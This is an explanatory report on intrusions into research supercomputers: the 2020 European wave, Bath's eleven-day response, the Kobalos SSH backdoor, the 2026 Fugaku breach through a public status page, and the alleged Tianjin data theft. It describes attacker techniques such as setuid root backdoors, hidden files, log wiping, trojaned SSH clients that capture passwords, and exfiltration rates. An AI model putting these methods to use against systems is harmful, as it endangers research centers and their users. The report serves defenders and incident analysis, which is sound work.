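| Four HZDR systems, Dresden | May 15 to May 22 | The wider incident affected them | HZDR |
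| CSCS, Switzerland | Outside access suspended by May 16 | Malicious activity and illegal access | SecurityWeek |

Some centers tightened access without having found an intruder. The Flemish universities' shared clusters showed "no abnormalities", but their operators revoked every SSH key uploaded before May 20, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020). They also limited logins to university networks, most Belgian internet providers and addresses that users had registered. In Göttingen, administrators searched for traces of the attack, found none and kept their systems open. In a notice, GWDG's *Information*, they asked users to delete old entries from their lists of authorized keys.

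### How the intruders moved and hid

On Friday, May 15, EGI CSIRT, the incident response team of a European organization that links research computing centers, published indicators of compromise from two incidents that it said "may or may not be correlated". In both, attackers had used stolen SSH credentials to move from one academic site to another. EGI could not confirm how the attackers had stolen the credentials, according to WeLiveSecurity's *European supercomputers hacked to mine cryptocurrency* (2020).

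In one incident the attackers had built a small mining network out of other people's machines. CloudSEK's *Malicious crypto miners compromise academic data centers* (2020) reproduces EGI's list of the jobs they gave to different hosts:

- Some hosts ran a hidden program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero.
- Other hosts relayed the miners' traffic, often through several machines in a row, to the server that coordinated the mining.
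- A third group ran general-purpose relay software. The attackers connected to these hosts over SSH, often through the anonymity network Tor.
- Tunnel hosts forwarded connections into private networks, whose machines the attackers could not reach directly from the internet.

A login node is a good place to tunnel traffic through because it is connected to both the internet and the compute nodes. According to The Cyber Post, the attackers in one case set the mining to run only at night, most likely so that nobody would notice the load.

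*Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), a summary by the British company Cado Security, lists three places from which the attackers in EGI's other incident logged in: the University of Krakow, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the China Science and Technology Network. The attackers left two programs, "fonts" and "low", on the victims' machines. At Bath, the program names began with a dot, which hides a file from an ordinary directory listing on Linux.

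The "fonts" program opened a command prompt, but the attackers had marked it "setuid", so it ran with the privileges of the file's owner instead of those of the person who started it. Root owned the file, so anyone with an ordinary account who ran it got root privileges. An attacker needed root access once to install the program, and after that any stolen login was enough to get root access again. The "low" program removed traces of the attacker from several log files.

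Cado examined samples of the malware for further clues. People in Germany, Britain, Spain and Switzerland had uploaded copies to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, so Cado listed those countries as possible locations of victims. Cado thought one group was probably behind both incidents because both involved logins from the same machine in Krakow. The mining server shared a security certificate with eight other servers. One was a machine in China that Cado tied to both incidents, and another belonged to a supercomputer cluster at an American university, which Cado contacted as a possible victim. These links are suggestive, but they all run through badly guarded university servers, which can have more than one intruder.

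It is also unclear how the attackers first gained root. The suspicion that they used CVE-2019-15666, a flaw in the Linux kernel, came from an anonymous comment on the website Slashdot on May 13. The commenter, who claimed to work in British supercomputing, wrote that the attackers were "possibly" using it. The comment also listed two of the network addresses that EGI published two days later, so the commenter probably had inside information, but the claim about the flaw was still a guess.

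KIT found better evidence. In a November conference talk, Buchmüller (2020) reported that investigators had recovered attack programs from two supercomputers. Both seemed to be adapted from published demonstrations of kernel flaws catalogued in 2017 and 2018. Buchmüller concluded that the attackers kept an up-to-date collection of such programs. They may therefore have used different flaws at different sites, depending on what each site had failed to patch.

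*Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, the short paper by Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues that accompanied the talk, also reports that the attackers collected records of typed commands, scrambled passwords, SSH private keys and password manager databases. The attackers used keys without a passphrase right away, and there were hints that they had tried to crack the passphrases of other keys on separate machines. They had also compromised some users' laptops and workstations, along with servers that sent jobs to the clusters automatically. KIT did not know how they had got into these machines, so the first theft may have happened on a machine that no computing center controlled.

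The closures all came within days of each other, but the break-ins had happened months earlier. Buchmüller dated them to between November 2019 and March 2020, so they went undetected for roughly two to six months. NEMO's operators gave a date of January 9, which falls within Buchmüller's range.

### Was the aim to mine cryptocurrency?

EGI's notice began, "A malicious group is currently targeting academic data centers for CPU mining purposes." The notice described only one of the two incidents, but ZDNet's headline the next day extended the mining claim to supercomputers across Europe. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) at first included ARCHER among the mining targets. The University of Edinburgh replied that reports of mining there were "incorrect", and The Block corrected its story on May 21. By then, EGI (2020) had issued a more cautious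 statement that reported mining malware only "in some instances".

The findings at individual sites are closer to Edinburgh's version. Buchmüller and colleagues reported that most systems had no miners or other indicators of compromise apart from the backdoor. Kranzlmüller at LRZ dismissed both mining and the theft of coronavirus research as "mere theories". Davenport did not believe the mining story either and thought mining might have been camouflage. That is hard to reconcile with KIT's findings, because miners meant as a decoy would have been left where people would find them.

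Better evidence came the following January from ESET, a Slovak security company that had exchanged information with CERN's security team and others who handled the break-ins. *A Wild Kobalos Appears* (Léveillé and Sanmillan, 2021) linked EGI's two incidents to different campaigns. The mining was incident 20200421. Incident 2020512 was part of the most widespread campaign of the period, for which nobody had identified any payload, meaning a program that did something for the attackers beyond keeping them inside. The numbers look like dates, April 21 and May 12, which would mean EGI opened the second file the day after ARCHER closed.

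Mining therefore explains some of the compromised machines but probably not the wave of closures. The other theory at the time was espionage. On May 13 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that hackers linked to the Chinese government were targeting coronavirus research, and the Slashdot commenter hinted at China because of the two addresses. But the attackers were using those addresses as stepping stones, as they did the University of Krakow, so the addresses are weak evidence of where the attackers were.

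Edinburgh found no evidence that the attack had affected research, client or personal data. In June, Bavarian police and prosecutors were still investigating whether anyone had stolen or falsified data at LRZ. Missing logs may partly explain the uncertainty. The "low" program deleted some logs, and Léveillé and Sanmillan wrote that most of the supercomputing victims had been poorly prepared to trace an intruder's actions.

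### Eleven days at Bath

Balena, the University of Bath's cluster, had 400 users, half of them students. In May 2020 the campus was closed because of the pandemic and no IT staff were on site. The cluster's manager was on paternity leave, and the cluster had no security incident plan. The university's first online exams were a week away. Bath's 25,000 computer users generally had one password for everything, including the exam system.

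At 11:23 on Monday night the manager forwarded an email about "Issues with ARCHER" to the system administrator. Davenport, a mathematician who was the cluster's academic lead, considers the subject line too weak for such a serious warning. On Tuesday at 1:36 p.m. the administrator, the IT security manager and a software engineer started work on the problem and asked Davenport to take command. An hour later he passed on a message from staff at other British centers describing the attack as "fairly co-ordinated".

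By 4:16 the team had identified an account with access to Balena that an intruder could have used. At 6:04 the administrator saw no sign that anyone had root access, but wanted to stop outgoing connections so that nobody could move from Balena to another site. Davenport agreed three minutes later. Late that night he approved an email telling the response team for British universities that an intruder had been in both Balena and the university's general Linux service. The engineer sent it on Wednesday morning, but it did not get through. Davenport discovered that filters were classifying all emails about the incident as spam.

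At 2:40 p.m. on Wednesday the administrator concluded that Balena was compromised, and by 3:27 it was offline. At 11:58 p.m., a group of regional computing centers sent the names of the two hidden files and their checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The group warned that the attackers might have compiled the programs separately on each machine, which would make the checksums differ. Davenport told everyone to ignore the checksums and look for the name, since nobody had "legitimate business with" a setuid file called .fonts.

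Deciding what to do about passwords was harder. Another supercomputing center, Isambard, suggested disabling all SSH keys, and Davenport worried about how much trouble this would cause users. On Thursday the team decided that everyone who had used Balena while it was compromised had to change their university password. Standard practice would have been to reset all 25,000 university passwords, three days before the exams. Davenport decided against it on Friday, and the deputy director of IT replied, "it's your call". Davenport knew that none of the 200 students on Balena should have an exam in the first week. But the team could not rule out that the attackers had installed something to record passwords, although there was no evidence of this. The team later admitted that it had not been clear enough about which users were affected.

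Reopening was also risky. Balena ran an old version of Linux, the company that had assembled the cluster had gone out of business, and an attempt to rebuild it with a newer version ran into file system problems. On May 20 the team still did not know how the attackers had gained root access, so it could not be sure that the newer version would keep them out. It decided to update the old version instead. Balena reopened at 3:19 p.m. on May 22, after nine days offline.

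Davenport thinks the flaw was a zero-day, meaning defenders did not know about it when the attackers used it. KIT found attacks on flaws from 2017 and 2018, so an old flaw is at least as likely on a machine like Balena, which was updated about once a year. But KIT recovered programs from only two systems, and Davenport said in 2026 that people without access to classified information still did not know the attackers' method.

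Davenport also criticized how the warnings had traveled. Jülich told the German branch of the supercomputer maker Cray, which told the British branch, which told ARCHER. Bath heard early because its manager belonged to the technical group for Britain's regional centers. Davenport said that group kept information to itself, and universities outside it were "much worse off". Communication inside Bath was also poor. Eight days into the incident, the head of research had to ask about a rumor, and the university's chief executive was "pretty angry". Meanwhile, the national response team asked Bath for a long list of details, most of which Bath had already sent.

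### New keys and second factors

ARCHER's operators planned to let users back in with a new password and an SSH key protected by a passphrase, according to The Cyber Post. An intruder who copied the key file from another site would still need the passphrase and the password. But a center can't check whether a user has put a passphrase on a private key, because it only sees the public key. An altered SSH program could also record both the passphrase and the password as the user typed them.

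LRZ initially let users retrieve results only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and they needed new passwords and keys. SuperMUC-NG had kept computing while cut off from the internet, so jobs already on the machine could continue.

Requiring a second login factor was more controversial. On May 26, British supercomputing staff discussed whether it was "an overkill response" that might hold up research, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). The notes also describe it as a reasonable way to limit movement between sites and record that American centers already used it widely. The staff worried mainly about automated work, such as large data transfers.

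KIT, which had to solve the same problem, reinstalled its two machines, reset every password and collected the old SSH keys for examination. It also changed how it attached storage, so that setuid files there would no longer give anyone extra privileges. When the machines returned in mid-June, users could log in only with a password, which stopped the automated workflows that many research groups depended on. Within six weeks KIT had built a system that allowed keys again, with two sets of rules.

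Users who want to work interactively must now log in with a password and a one-time code, which unlocks their SSH keys for an hour. Keys for automated jobs need no code, but an administrator must approve each one, and it expires after a month. Each of these keys can run only one command, from one network address or a small range of addresses, so someone who steals it can do little with it from anywhere else.

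Users register all their keys on a central website, and the cluster ignores any key listed in a home directory. Intruders can no longer keep access to an account by adding their own key.

Early on, some users of the new system lost the only device that produced their codes, and others had registered so many devices that the server rejected valid codes. Other operators in Baden-Württemberg were planning to adopt KIT's second factor, according to bwHPC (2020).

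Bath's next cluster has two sets of head nodes, the machines that control it, so administrators can update one set while the other keeps the cluster running. Davenport's broader complaint was that SSH's designers were worried about outsiders listening on the network. He said users' known_hosts and configuration files are "the answer to a villain's prayer" once an intruder is on the machine.

### Kobalos

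While the centers were reopening, ESET was investigating different malware on academic clusters. Kobalos is a backdoor, a hidden way into a machine that bypasses the normal login. It usually sat inside an altered copy of the OpenSSH server, which still worked normally for ordinary users. When a connection came from a particular port on the caller's machine, Kobalos took over and required a private key and a password. A caller who supplied both could read and change files or run any command.

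Léveillé and Sanmillan were impressed by how well the backdoor was hidden. It took up about 25 kilobytes, and its code was deliberately tangled to frustrate analysis. The intruders forged the dates on files they replaced, so an administrator looking for recent changes would see nothing odd. They could also turn any infected machine into a control server for the others, so they did not need to rent one and could reach machines behind a firewall. Versions existed for Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris. Some unused text in the program referred to Windows 3.11 and Windows 95, so parts of it may be decades old, but the earliest infection that a victim confirmed was in late 2019.

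The port number trick also let ESET find Kobalos infections by scanning the internet from that port and looking for servers that responded abnormally. ESET found only tens of infected machines, compared with tens of thousands for Ebury, another SSH backdoor it had studied earlier. The victims included supercomputers and university networks in Europe, a large internet provider in Asia, and a security software company in North America. None seem to have found Kobalos before ESET contacted them.

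Most of the infected machines that ESET investigated also had an altered SSH client, the program users run to connect to other sites. It saved the username, password and destination of each login in a file for the intruders. The Stakkato intruder had used the same basic method in 2004, and Léveillé and Sanmillan thought that it might explain why so many academic networks were infected. The client disguised the file by just adding 123 to the value of each byte, which was very simple compared with the rest of Kobalos. The researchers did not know how the intruders had first gained root, but some of the machines were running old or unpatched software, so a known flaw seemed more likely than a secret one. ESET advised administrators to require a second factor for SSH.

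ESET did not claim that Kobalos was behind the May closures. In a public statement, it described the other supercomputer incidents of 2020 as "perhaps unrelated", according to insideHPC's *Report UK firm says HPC clusters under attack* (2021). The research paper treats Kobalos, the mining and the widespread attacks with no known payload as three campaigns between late 2019 and mid-2020. The attackers' methods and skill differed between campaigns, but they used some of the same network addresses. After months of investigation, ESET and the research centers' security teams still could not tell whether the overlap was a coincidence.

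Some of KIT's findings are consistent with a connection to Kobalos. Its investigators dated the earliest break-ins to November 2019, about when Kobalos first appeared, and also found altered SSH programs. But intruders had been altering SSH programs for at least sixteen years, and separate groups could have used the same compromised university servers. The motive for two of the campaigns is also unknown. Administrators of the supercomputers infected with Kobalos told ESET that nobody had tried to mine cryptocurrency on them or run any other heavy computation.

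## How did a public status page lead intruders into Fugaku?

In November 2026, intruders broke into the servers that administrators use to run Fugaku, Japan's fastest supercomputer. They collected 430 private keys that users had stored there for logging in to other systems. Attackers had used stolen keys to get from one European supercomputer to the next in 2020. The intruders in Japan started with a public web page that showed how Fugaku was running and not, as far as anyone has established, with a stolen login.

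Fugaku is in Kobe and belongs to RIKEN, a government-backed research institute that developed it with the electronics company Fujitsu. It can perform about 442 quadrillion calculations a second. Scientists and companies use it for large simulations, some of them for industrial and military technology, according to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026). Fugaku is also the central machine of HPCI, a national scheme that links the computers of Japanese universities and research institutes, so a researcher with a Fugaku account may well have accounts at other centers.

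RIKEN published notices about the intrusion on November 16 and 20 and reported to a science ministry committee on December 3. Nearly everything known about the case comes from these three statements, and the December report corrects the November 16 notice on how the intruders got in.

### From the dashboard to the servers behind it

The first notice said that between November 10 and 13 the intruders used the status page to reach the internal network from which staff operate Fugaku. They then took control of several servers on that network and planted malware on some of them, according to *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), a report on the notice by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

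A dashboard is a plausible way in because it displays data from inside the machine. If the web server can query internal machines, anyone who takes control of it can try to reach them too. It is safest for an internal server to send the data to the web server every few minutes, so that the web server never has to connect inward. RIKEN has not said how its dashboard got its data.

On November 16 RIKEN was still investigating the exact method, but the first remedy it listed was to deal with "the exploited software vulnerability". Installing patches would not have kept the intruders out, though. On December 3 RIKEN told the committee that they had taken advantage of a combination of separate settings, not a software vulnerability, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026).

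RIKEN has not published the settings, but this could happen in the following way. Suppose a firewall lets the web server reach one monitoring machine, which accepts any request from the web server and has a management key on its disk. An administrator could defend each of these choices separately, but together they create a path from the public internet to the management key.

This makes it harder for other centers to learn from the case. If the cause had been a flaw in a particular program, they could check whether they had the affected version and install the patch. A bad combination of settings has no CVE number, and a scanner for outdated software won't find it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center had a similar problem in 2004, when the last hole its staff found was a single setting on a file server. Other centers can check for the Fugaku combination only if RIKEN describes it.

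The Japanese government had warned about this kind of exposure on November 5, five days before the intrusion began. Its National Cybersecurity Office said that attackers seemed to be searching public websites on a large scale for ways in, probably using AI. The office had seen break-ins through management screens and functions exposed to the internet by mistake, and it asked organizations to expose as little as possible. RIKEN has not said whether the intruders at Fugaku used AI.

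### From Tuesday to Sunday

The times below come from RIKEN's first notice, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported it. The last column shows each event's time relative to RIKEN's confirmation of the intrusion.

| Date and time | Event | Time from confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, November 10 | Earliest date of the intrusion | About 3 days before |
| Thursday, November 12 | RIKEN and its maintenance contractor detect suspicious traffic and start investigating | 17 to 41 hours before |
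| Friday, November 13, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms unauthorized access | 0 |
| Friday, 20:59 | RIKEN informs the science ministry | 4 h 26 min |
| Friday, 22:07 | RIKEN isolates the system the intruders had come through | 5 h 34 min |
| Saturday, November 14, 04:30 | RIKEN suspends Fugaku's operation and cuts off outside access | 11 h 57 min |
| Saturday, 20:20 | RIKEN replaces the management keys | 27 h 47 min |
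| Sunday, November 15, 10:51 | RIKEN informs the other HPCI institutions | 42 h 18 min |
| Sunday, 16:18 | RIKEN emails users, having disabled all their login keys, and stops all jobs | 47 h 45 min |

RIKEN noticed the intruders between one and three days after they got in, whereas the intruders in the German supercomputers in 2020 went undetected for roughly two to six months. But a private key file is at most a few kilobytes, so an intruder could copy all 430 in seconds. RIKEN has not said when the intruders copied the keys, and they may have done so before anybody saw the suspicious traffic.

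RIKEN and the contractor took between 17 and 41 hours to establish that the traffic was an intrusion. (The range is wide because the notice gives no time of day for the detection.) RIKEN isolated the system five and a half hours later, more than an hour after the ministry heard about the intrusion. In the meantime, the intruders could have copied more files, hidden more programs or deleted logs. RIKEN has not explained the delay, though a defender may have good reasons to wait, such as finding out which other servers the intruders control before alerting them.

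RIKEN closed all outside access six hours and 23 minutes after isolating that system. The minister responsible, Yoshihiro Seki, later said that RIKEN had discovered on Saturday that the intruders had taken a key giving administrator access to Fugaku's servers. He also said that RIKEN had identified the web page they came through only on Sunday, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). RIKEN may therefore not have fully understood the route it was closing on Friday night, and someone with the administrator key might have had another way in. But RIKEN dates the end of the intrusion to November 13 and has not reported any access after it isolated the system.

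The stolen administrator key was less dangerous after 4:30 on Saturday morning, because nobody could connect from outside to use it. It still worked for almost 16 hours, until RIKEN replaced the management keys. Jobs also kept running inside Fugaku until Sunday afternoon. A job the intruders had submitted, or a program they had left that could connect outward, could have stayed active during that time, but RIKEN has not reported finding either.

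For the other centers, the most important delay was RIKEN's delay in warning them. The HPCI institutions heard about the intrusion 42 hours after RIKEN had confirmed it, and Fugaku's users heard five and a half hours after that. Until they were warned, users had no reason to cancel keys the intruders had copied, and the other centers had no reason to suspect logins made with those keys. RIKEN has not said when it discovered that the intruders had taken users' keys, so some of the delay may have been unavoidable. Still, a short warning on Friday night would have given the other centers a day and a half more to watch their logs.

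On Sunday, before RIKEN had announced the intrusion, people began posting on X about the warning email and about claims that someone had read files in users' home directories. RIKEN confirmed on Monday that the email was genuine, according to *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问* (Qian, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That report and the summary at the top of RIKEN's notice both dated the intrusion to November 12, but the notice's detailed findings put the start two days earlier.

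### What the intruders took

The intruders got into two stores of information. One was the authentication system, which held the account records of up to 4,222 users of Fugaku and up to 375 users of Rikyu, RIKEN's new supercomputer for AI research. Rikyu has 1,600 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to RIKEN (2026), and had been in full operation for less than a month. RIKEN has not said that the intruders entered Rikyu itself.

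At first RIKEN listed only names, email addresses and, for Fugaku, user IDs. By November 20 it had analyzed the logs further, partly with AI, and found that the intruders had also accessed Fugaku users' postal addresses, employers, telephone numbers and "other attribute information", as well as records of the type of document each user had shown to prove their identity. RIKEN said it had not confirmed any outside misuse of these records but would treat them as leaked.

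It is unclear what the other attributes are. Under its 2020 rules on users' personal data, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」利用者及び HPCI-ID 保有者の個人に関するデータの取扱について*, RIKEN collects nationality, dates of entry to Japan, and whether users, members of their households or their collaborators belong to a military organization. It collects some of this for export controls, and it also takes copies of passports, driving licenses or other identity documents. RIKEN has not said that the intruders reached all of this, and it has found no evidence that copies of the documents leaked.

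The other store was users' home directories. RIKEN found traces of someone collecting and moving 430 private keys, which belonged to some of the users and gave access to systems outside RIKEN. Of these keys, 233 had no passphrase, so a thief could use them immediately. The other 197 had passphrases, but a thief can guess those on their own computer, where no server limits the number of guesses. A weak passphrase therefore gives the owner only a little more time.

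Fifty-four percent of the keys had no passphrase, compared with 62% in the sample that Schechter and colleagues published in 2006. Neither sample was random, so the difference may mean nothing, but leaving unprotected keys on a shared machine was clearly still common twenty years later.

The first notice had also mentioned access keys, which give access to cloud services and other online accounts. The two kinds of private key in the later breakdown already add up to 430, so that total includes no access keys. Either the intruders took none, or RIKEN has not published a count.

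Several news reports confused the account records with the keys. Udinmwen's *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (2026), a TechRadar article, has a web page title that describes hackers stealing "credentials for over 4,500 users". Kommersant's *Японский суперкомпьютер Fugaku взломали хакеры* (2026) reported that the credentials of 4,597 users were at risk. That number is the total for the account records (4,222 plus 375), and RIKEN's description of those records does not include passwords or keys. RIKEN has not said how many people owned the 430 keys, but it was probably fewer than 430 because one person can have several.

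Xinhua's English report also said that the intruders had accessed Fugaku's "operating system", which is probably a mistranslation. RIKEN's notice refers to the system for operating the machine, meaning the management servers and their network. It does not say that anyone tampered with the operating system on the compute nodes.

### Why RIKEN could not cancel the stolen keys

On Sunday RIKEN disabled every user's login key for Fugaku. This did not affect the 430 stolen keys, because they were for other machines.

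A chemist who uses Fugaku might also have an account on a university's cluster. To copy results there, she keeps a private key without a passphrase in her Fugaku home directory, and the matching public key is in her university account's list of authorized keys. If a thief copies the private key, the copy will open her university account even if RIKEN deletes the original, closes her Fugaku account or shuts down Fugaku. Adding a passphrase to the original won't help either, because the thief's copy will still have none. Only the chemist or the university can block the thief's key, by removing the public key from her university account's list.

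RIKEN therefore contacted the keys' owners individually and asked them to cancel the keys at each site and create new ones. If a thief has already used the chemist's key, she also needs to check the list for keys the thief may have added.

On the day the intrusion became public, Kyoto University decided to turn on multi-factor authentication so that nobody could enter its supercomputer with only a key stolen from Fugaku, according to Ifeng's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Nikkei Asia. The decision protected every account at once, including those of users who had not read RIKEN's email.

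The intruders had already tried some of the stolen credentials at other sites, but it is less clear whether they got in anywhere. RIKEN's first notice said that they had attempted to connect to other systems. After RIKEN's second notice, Kobe Shimbun's *スパコン「富岳」不正アクセスで認証情報430件流出 理研が調査委員会を設置へ* (2026) reported traces of connections to outside systems, but the December report again mentioned only attempts. These accounts may describe the same evidence, because logs in Kobe could show a connection to another site's SSH server without showing whether the server accepted the key. Investigators need the other site's logs to find out.

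In its 2021 white paper on Fugaku's security, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー*, RIKEN had told users that the center was responsible for the machine, its software and its network, and that they were responsible for their own data, accounts and credentials. By that division, the owners of the 233 unprotected keys had been careless, but the intruders reached those keys through RIKEN's network, which was the center's responsibility. The sites that now had to deal with the stolen keys controlled neither that network nor how the owners protected their keys.

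### Separating the public pages from the management network

RIKEN will not reopen Fugaku until it has separated its public services from the management network. An intruder who takes over a status page should then be unable to reach anything else from it. RIKEN also plans to rebuild the affected servers, change the network's layout and introduce AI-based security measures. It has not given a date. By December 5, Fugaku had been closed for three weeks.

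Fugaku's operating budget for the fiscal year is about 14 billion yen ($88 million), according to Ifeng, so three weeks account for roughly 800 million yen ($5 million). That is only a rough guide to the cost of the closure, because RIKEN presumably saved some electricity and the figure leaves out the investigation and the work researchers could not do. About 13 billion yen of the budget is for electricity, other utilities and running costs. RIKEN said the budget included security but acknowledged that the security share was comparatively small.

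Katsunari Yoshioka, a security researcher at Yokohama National University, told Nikkei Asia that the number of compromised servers raised questions about how well RIKEN could contain an intrusion. He wanted investigators to check whether RIKEN had properly isolated important internal systems from internet-facing ones and had adequate access controls. The December report largely supports his concerns. The settings that let the intruders in did not properly separate the systems, and the intruders then took control of several servers.

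An earlier intruder had also got into an HPCI management server. In 2021 the University of Tokyo discovered that someone had had administrator access from September 15 to October 5 to a temporary server for managing HPCI users, according to its Information Technology Center's *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021). The server held about 400 user IDs with encrypted passwords. At both centers, the intruders got into a smaller server that held user information, and there is no sign that they wanted to run calculations.

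The maintenance contractor's role in the Fugaku case is still unclear. RIKEN pays an outside company to maintain the operations system, and the two investigated the suspicious traffic together. RIKEN has not blamed the contractor for the settings or the delays, but it plans to revise the division of duties so that they can respond faster in an emergency, which suggests that the existing division slowed them down. People who notice strange traffic can respond much faster if they are allowed to disconnect a server without first asking another organization.

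RIKEN is setting up an investigation committee with outside experts and has briefed the police in Saitama and Hyogo prefectures. Seki said his ministry would consider how to apply the lessons across Japan's research computing centers. For that, RIKEN would have to share details of the settings with the centers, even if it doesn't publish them. RIKEN has not named the outside systems where the intruders tried the stolen credentials.

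RIKEN has also been unable to say what happened to the research data. The first notice listed users' research files among the material that the intruders took or may have taken. In December, RIKEN said it had still not confirmed any specific fact showing that research results had leaked. This is weak reassurance for anyone who kept unpublished work in a home directory, because the intruders could read at least some of those directories.

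## What can be established about the Tianjin and Lengau breaches?

Outsiders know much less about two breaches that became public earlier in 2026 than about the Fugaku intrusion, which they can follow almost hour by hour from what RIKEN published. Nearly everything known about the alleged theft from China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin comes from the person selling the files and from experts who looked at samples. The operator of Lengau, South Africa's national supercomputer, and a government minister have both confirmed a break-in there but have said little about how it happened.

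### Files for sale from Tianjin

The *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) from SpyCloud, a company that sells protection against stolen logins, reports that on February 4, 2026, someone using the name airborneshark1 offered more than 10 petabytes of data from the Tianjin center on BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data. Ten petabytes would fill about 10,000 good laptops. Two days later, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on the messaging service Telegram. SpyCloud thinks the same person used both names.

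CNN's Isaac Yee brought the alleged breach of the Tianjin center to a wide audience in April with *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. The center serves more than 6,000 clients, including defense agencies. FlamingChina claimed to have data linked to China's main military aircraft maker, its commercial aircraft maker and its National University of Defense Technology.

The cybersecurity researcher Marc Hofer reviewed the samples in *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, on the blog NetAskari. They came to a few gigabytes and included reports, handbooks, radar data and simulations of weapons hitting targets. Screenshots showed the center's internal directories and some users' login details. One document, a 2025 test report on a bunker-penetrating weapon, was marked "secret" with a ten-year classification period. "Secret" is the lowest of China's three grades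 of state secret, so the marking does not by itself support Yee's description of documents as "highly classified" in her opening sentence. SpyCloud also found a user manual for a cluster called HPC1 and a pirated copy of an engineering program.

Hofer judged the samples genuine but did not claim expertise in weapons. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Yee that the files were what one would expect from a center with such varied customers. CNN could not verify where the files came from.

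In late March Hofer reached someone on Telegram who claimed to be the thief, and described the conversation in *NSCC hack*, on NetAskari. The person claimed to have entered through a "compromised VPN domain controller" and to have spent six months copying the data with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A VPN (virtual private network) gives outside users an encrypted connection into a private network. A domain controller is a server that manages a network's accounts and logins, so an intruder who controlled one could pose as many different users. Yee's version mentions only a "compromised VPN domain", which could describe a much less serious compromise. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, an analysis on an aerospace news site, reports that the center offers its customers a VPN login. That is consistent with the claim, but many centers offer one.

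If the copying was finished when the files went on sale, it had begun by early August 2025. The person who claimed the theft also told Hofer that the access still worked. If that was true, the center had still not shut the intruder out seven weeks after its data was publicly advertised.

Fliegerfaust treats the seller's inconsistent prices as a reason for doubt. SpyCloud reported a price of 10 Monero, or about $320, for everything. Hofer saw an offer to show the list of files for $3,000, and Yee reported thousands of dollars for a preview and hundreds of thousands for the full set. Much of this discrepancy probably comes from an error in SpyCloud's conversion, because $320 was roughly the price of one Monero at the time. Ten would have cost about $3,200, close to the price Hofer saw for the list. The seller's prices may therefore have been consistent, with one for a preview and a much higher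 one for the data.

### Could 10 petabytes leave unnoticed?

Copying ten petabytes (80 quadrillion bits) in six months (about 15.8 million seconds) requires an average of 5 gigabits per second, or about 55 terabytes a day. Copying for only eight hours each night would require 15 gigabits per second.

Reading the files from disk at that speed would not have been conspicuous. Five gigabits per second is about 630 megabytes per second, and the file system of a large cluster can deliver many times that. The theft would more likely have been noticed on the internet connection. Research centers often have links of 10 to 100 gigabits per second. The copying would fill half of a 10-gigabit link, and other users would probably complain about slow transfers. It would use only a twentieth of a 100-gigabit link, which could go unnoticed amid the normal variation in traffic as scientists move their results.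 The speed of Tianjin's links at the time is not public.

Cary thought the thief had avoided attention by sending small amounts of data to many servers. The table shows how much this would reduce the traffic to each server.

| Receiving machines | Average rate to each | Data stored on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 gigabits per second | 10 petabytes |
| 100 | 50 megabits per second | 100 terabytes |
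| 1,000 | 5 megabits per second | 10 terabytes |
| 10,000 | 0.5 megabits per second | 1 terabyte |

With a thousand machines, each connection would carry about as much data as a video stream, too little to trigger an alarm set to detect one large transfer. But the center's total outgoing traffic would still be 5 gigabits per second higher for half a year. Hofer therefore expected that somebody would eventually notice, and suspected help from an insider. An insider could have ignored or silenced the warnings, but carrying the data out by hand would have been hard, since 10 petabytes fills 500 disks of 20 terabytes each.

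A center with fast links could miss a theft of this size if nobody tracked how much data left each month and where it went. Storing the data is harder to explain. The malware archivist vx-underground estimated that even the cheapest kind of online storage would cost about $43,000 a month for 10 petabytes, according to PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026). A few months of storage would use up much of the asking price. The person claiming the theft said the botnet also stored the data, which would cost nothing. But few hijacked machines have 10 terabytes to spare, and their owners clean or replace them all the time, so the thief would need either many thousands of machines or a way to replace lost pieces. The person told Hofer that the system replaced damaged pieces by downloading them from Tianjin again.

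Hofer saw a screenshot of the botnet's storage that showed roughly the claimed amount. Screenshots are easy to fake, and Hofer received no new files.

### What a few gigabytes prove

If the samples came to 5 gigabytes, they were one two-millionth of the advertised total. Anyone with access could copy that much in about seven minutes over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. The samples are good evidence that somebody obtained internal files, but almost no evidence of how many.

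The screenshots of directories don't confirm the total either, because an intruder can list the names and sizes of files without copying them. The intruder could have added up the sizes of all the files in view and advertised the sum, which could be far more than they took. The Tianjin center might well hold the advertised 10 petabytes, since Lengau, a much smaller machine, has 4 petabytes of storage.

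A buyer could test the claim by picking files at random from the full list and asking for them. A seller who had only half the data would have about one chance in a thousand of producing all of ten requested files. The test would not work if the seller really did still have access, because they could fetch each file on request. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a test.

The total also matters less than the headlines make it seem, because much of what a supercomputer stores is raw simulation output, which is bulky and hard for an outsider to use. A thief who took only the most valuable thousandth of the data could copy those 10 terabytes over six months at 5 megabits per second, a rate that almost no center would notice.

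CNN asked China's science ministry and its internet regulator for comment. Underhill (2026) reports in *Alleged 10 Petabyte Data Theft From China’s Tianjin Supercomputing Hub* that Chinese authorities had neither confirmed the breach nor answered by April 10. Fliegerfaust found no warning on the center's notices page that day, but the newest entry was from June 2023, so a warning probably would not have appeared there in any case. Officials do not seem to have confirmed or denied the breach since.

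### Two attacks on Lengau in a week

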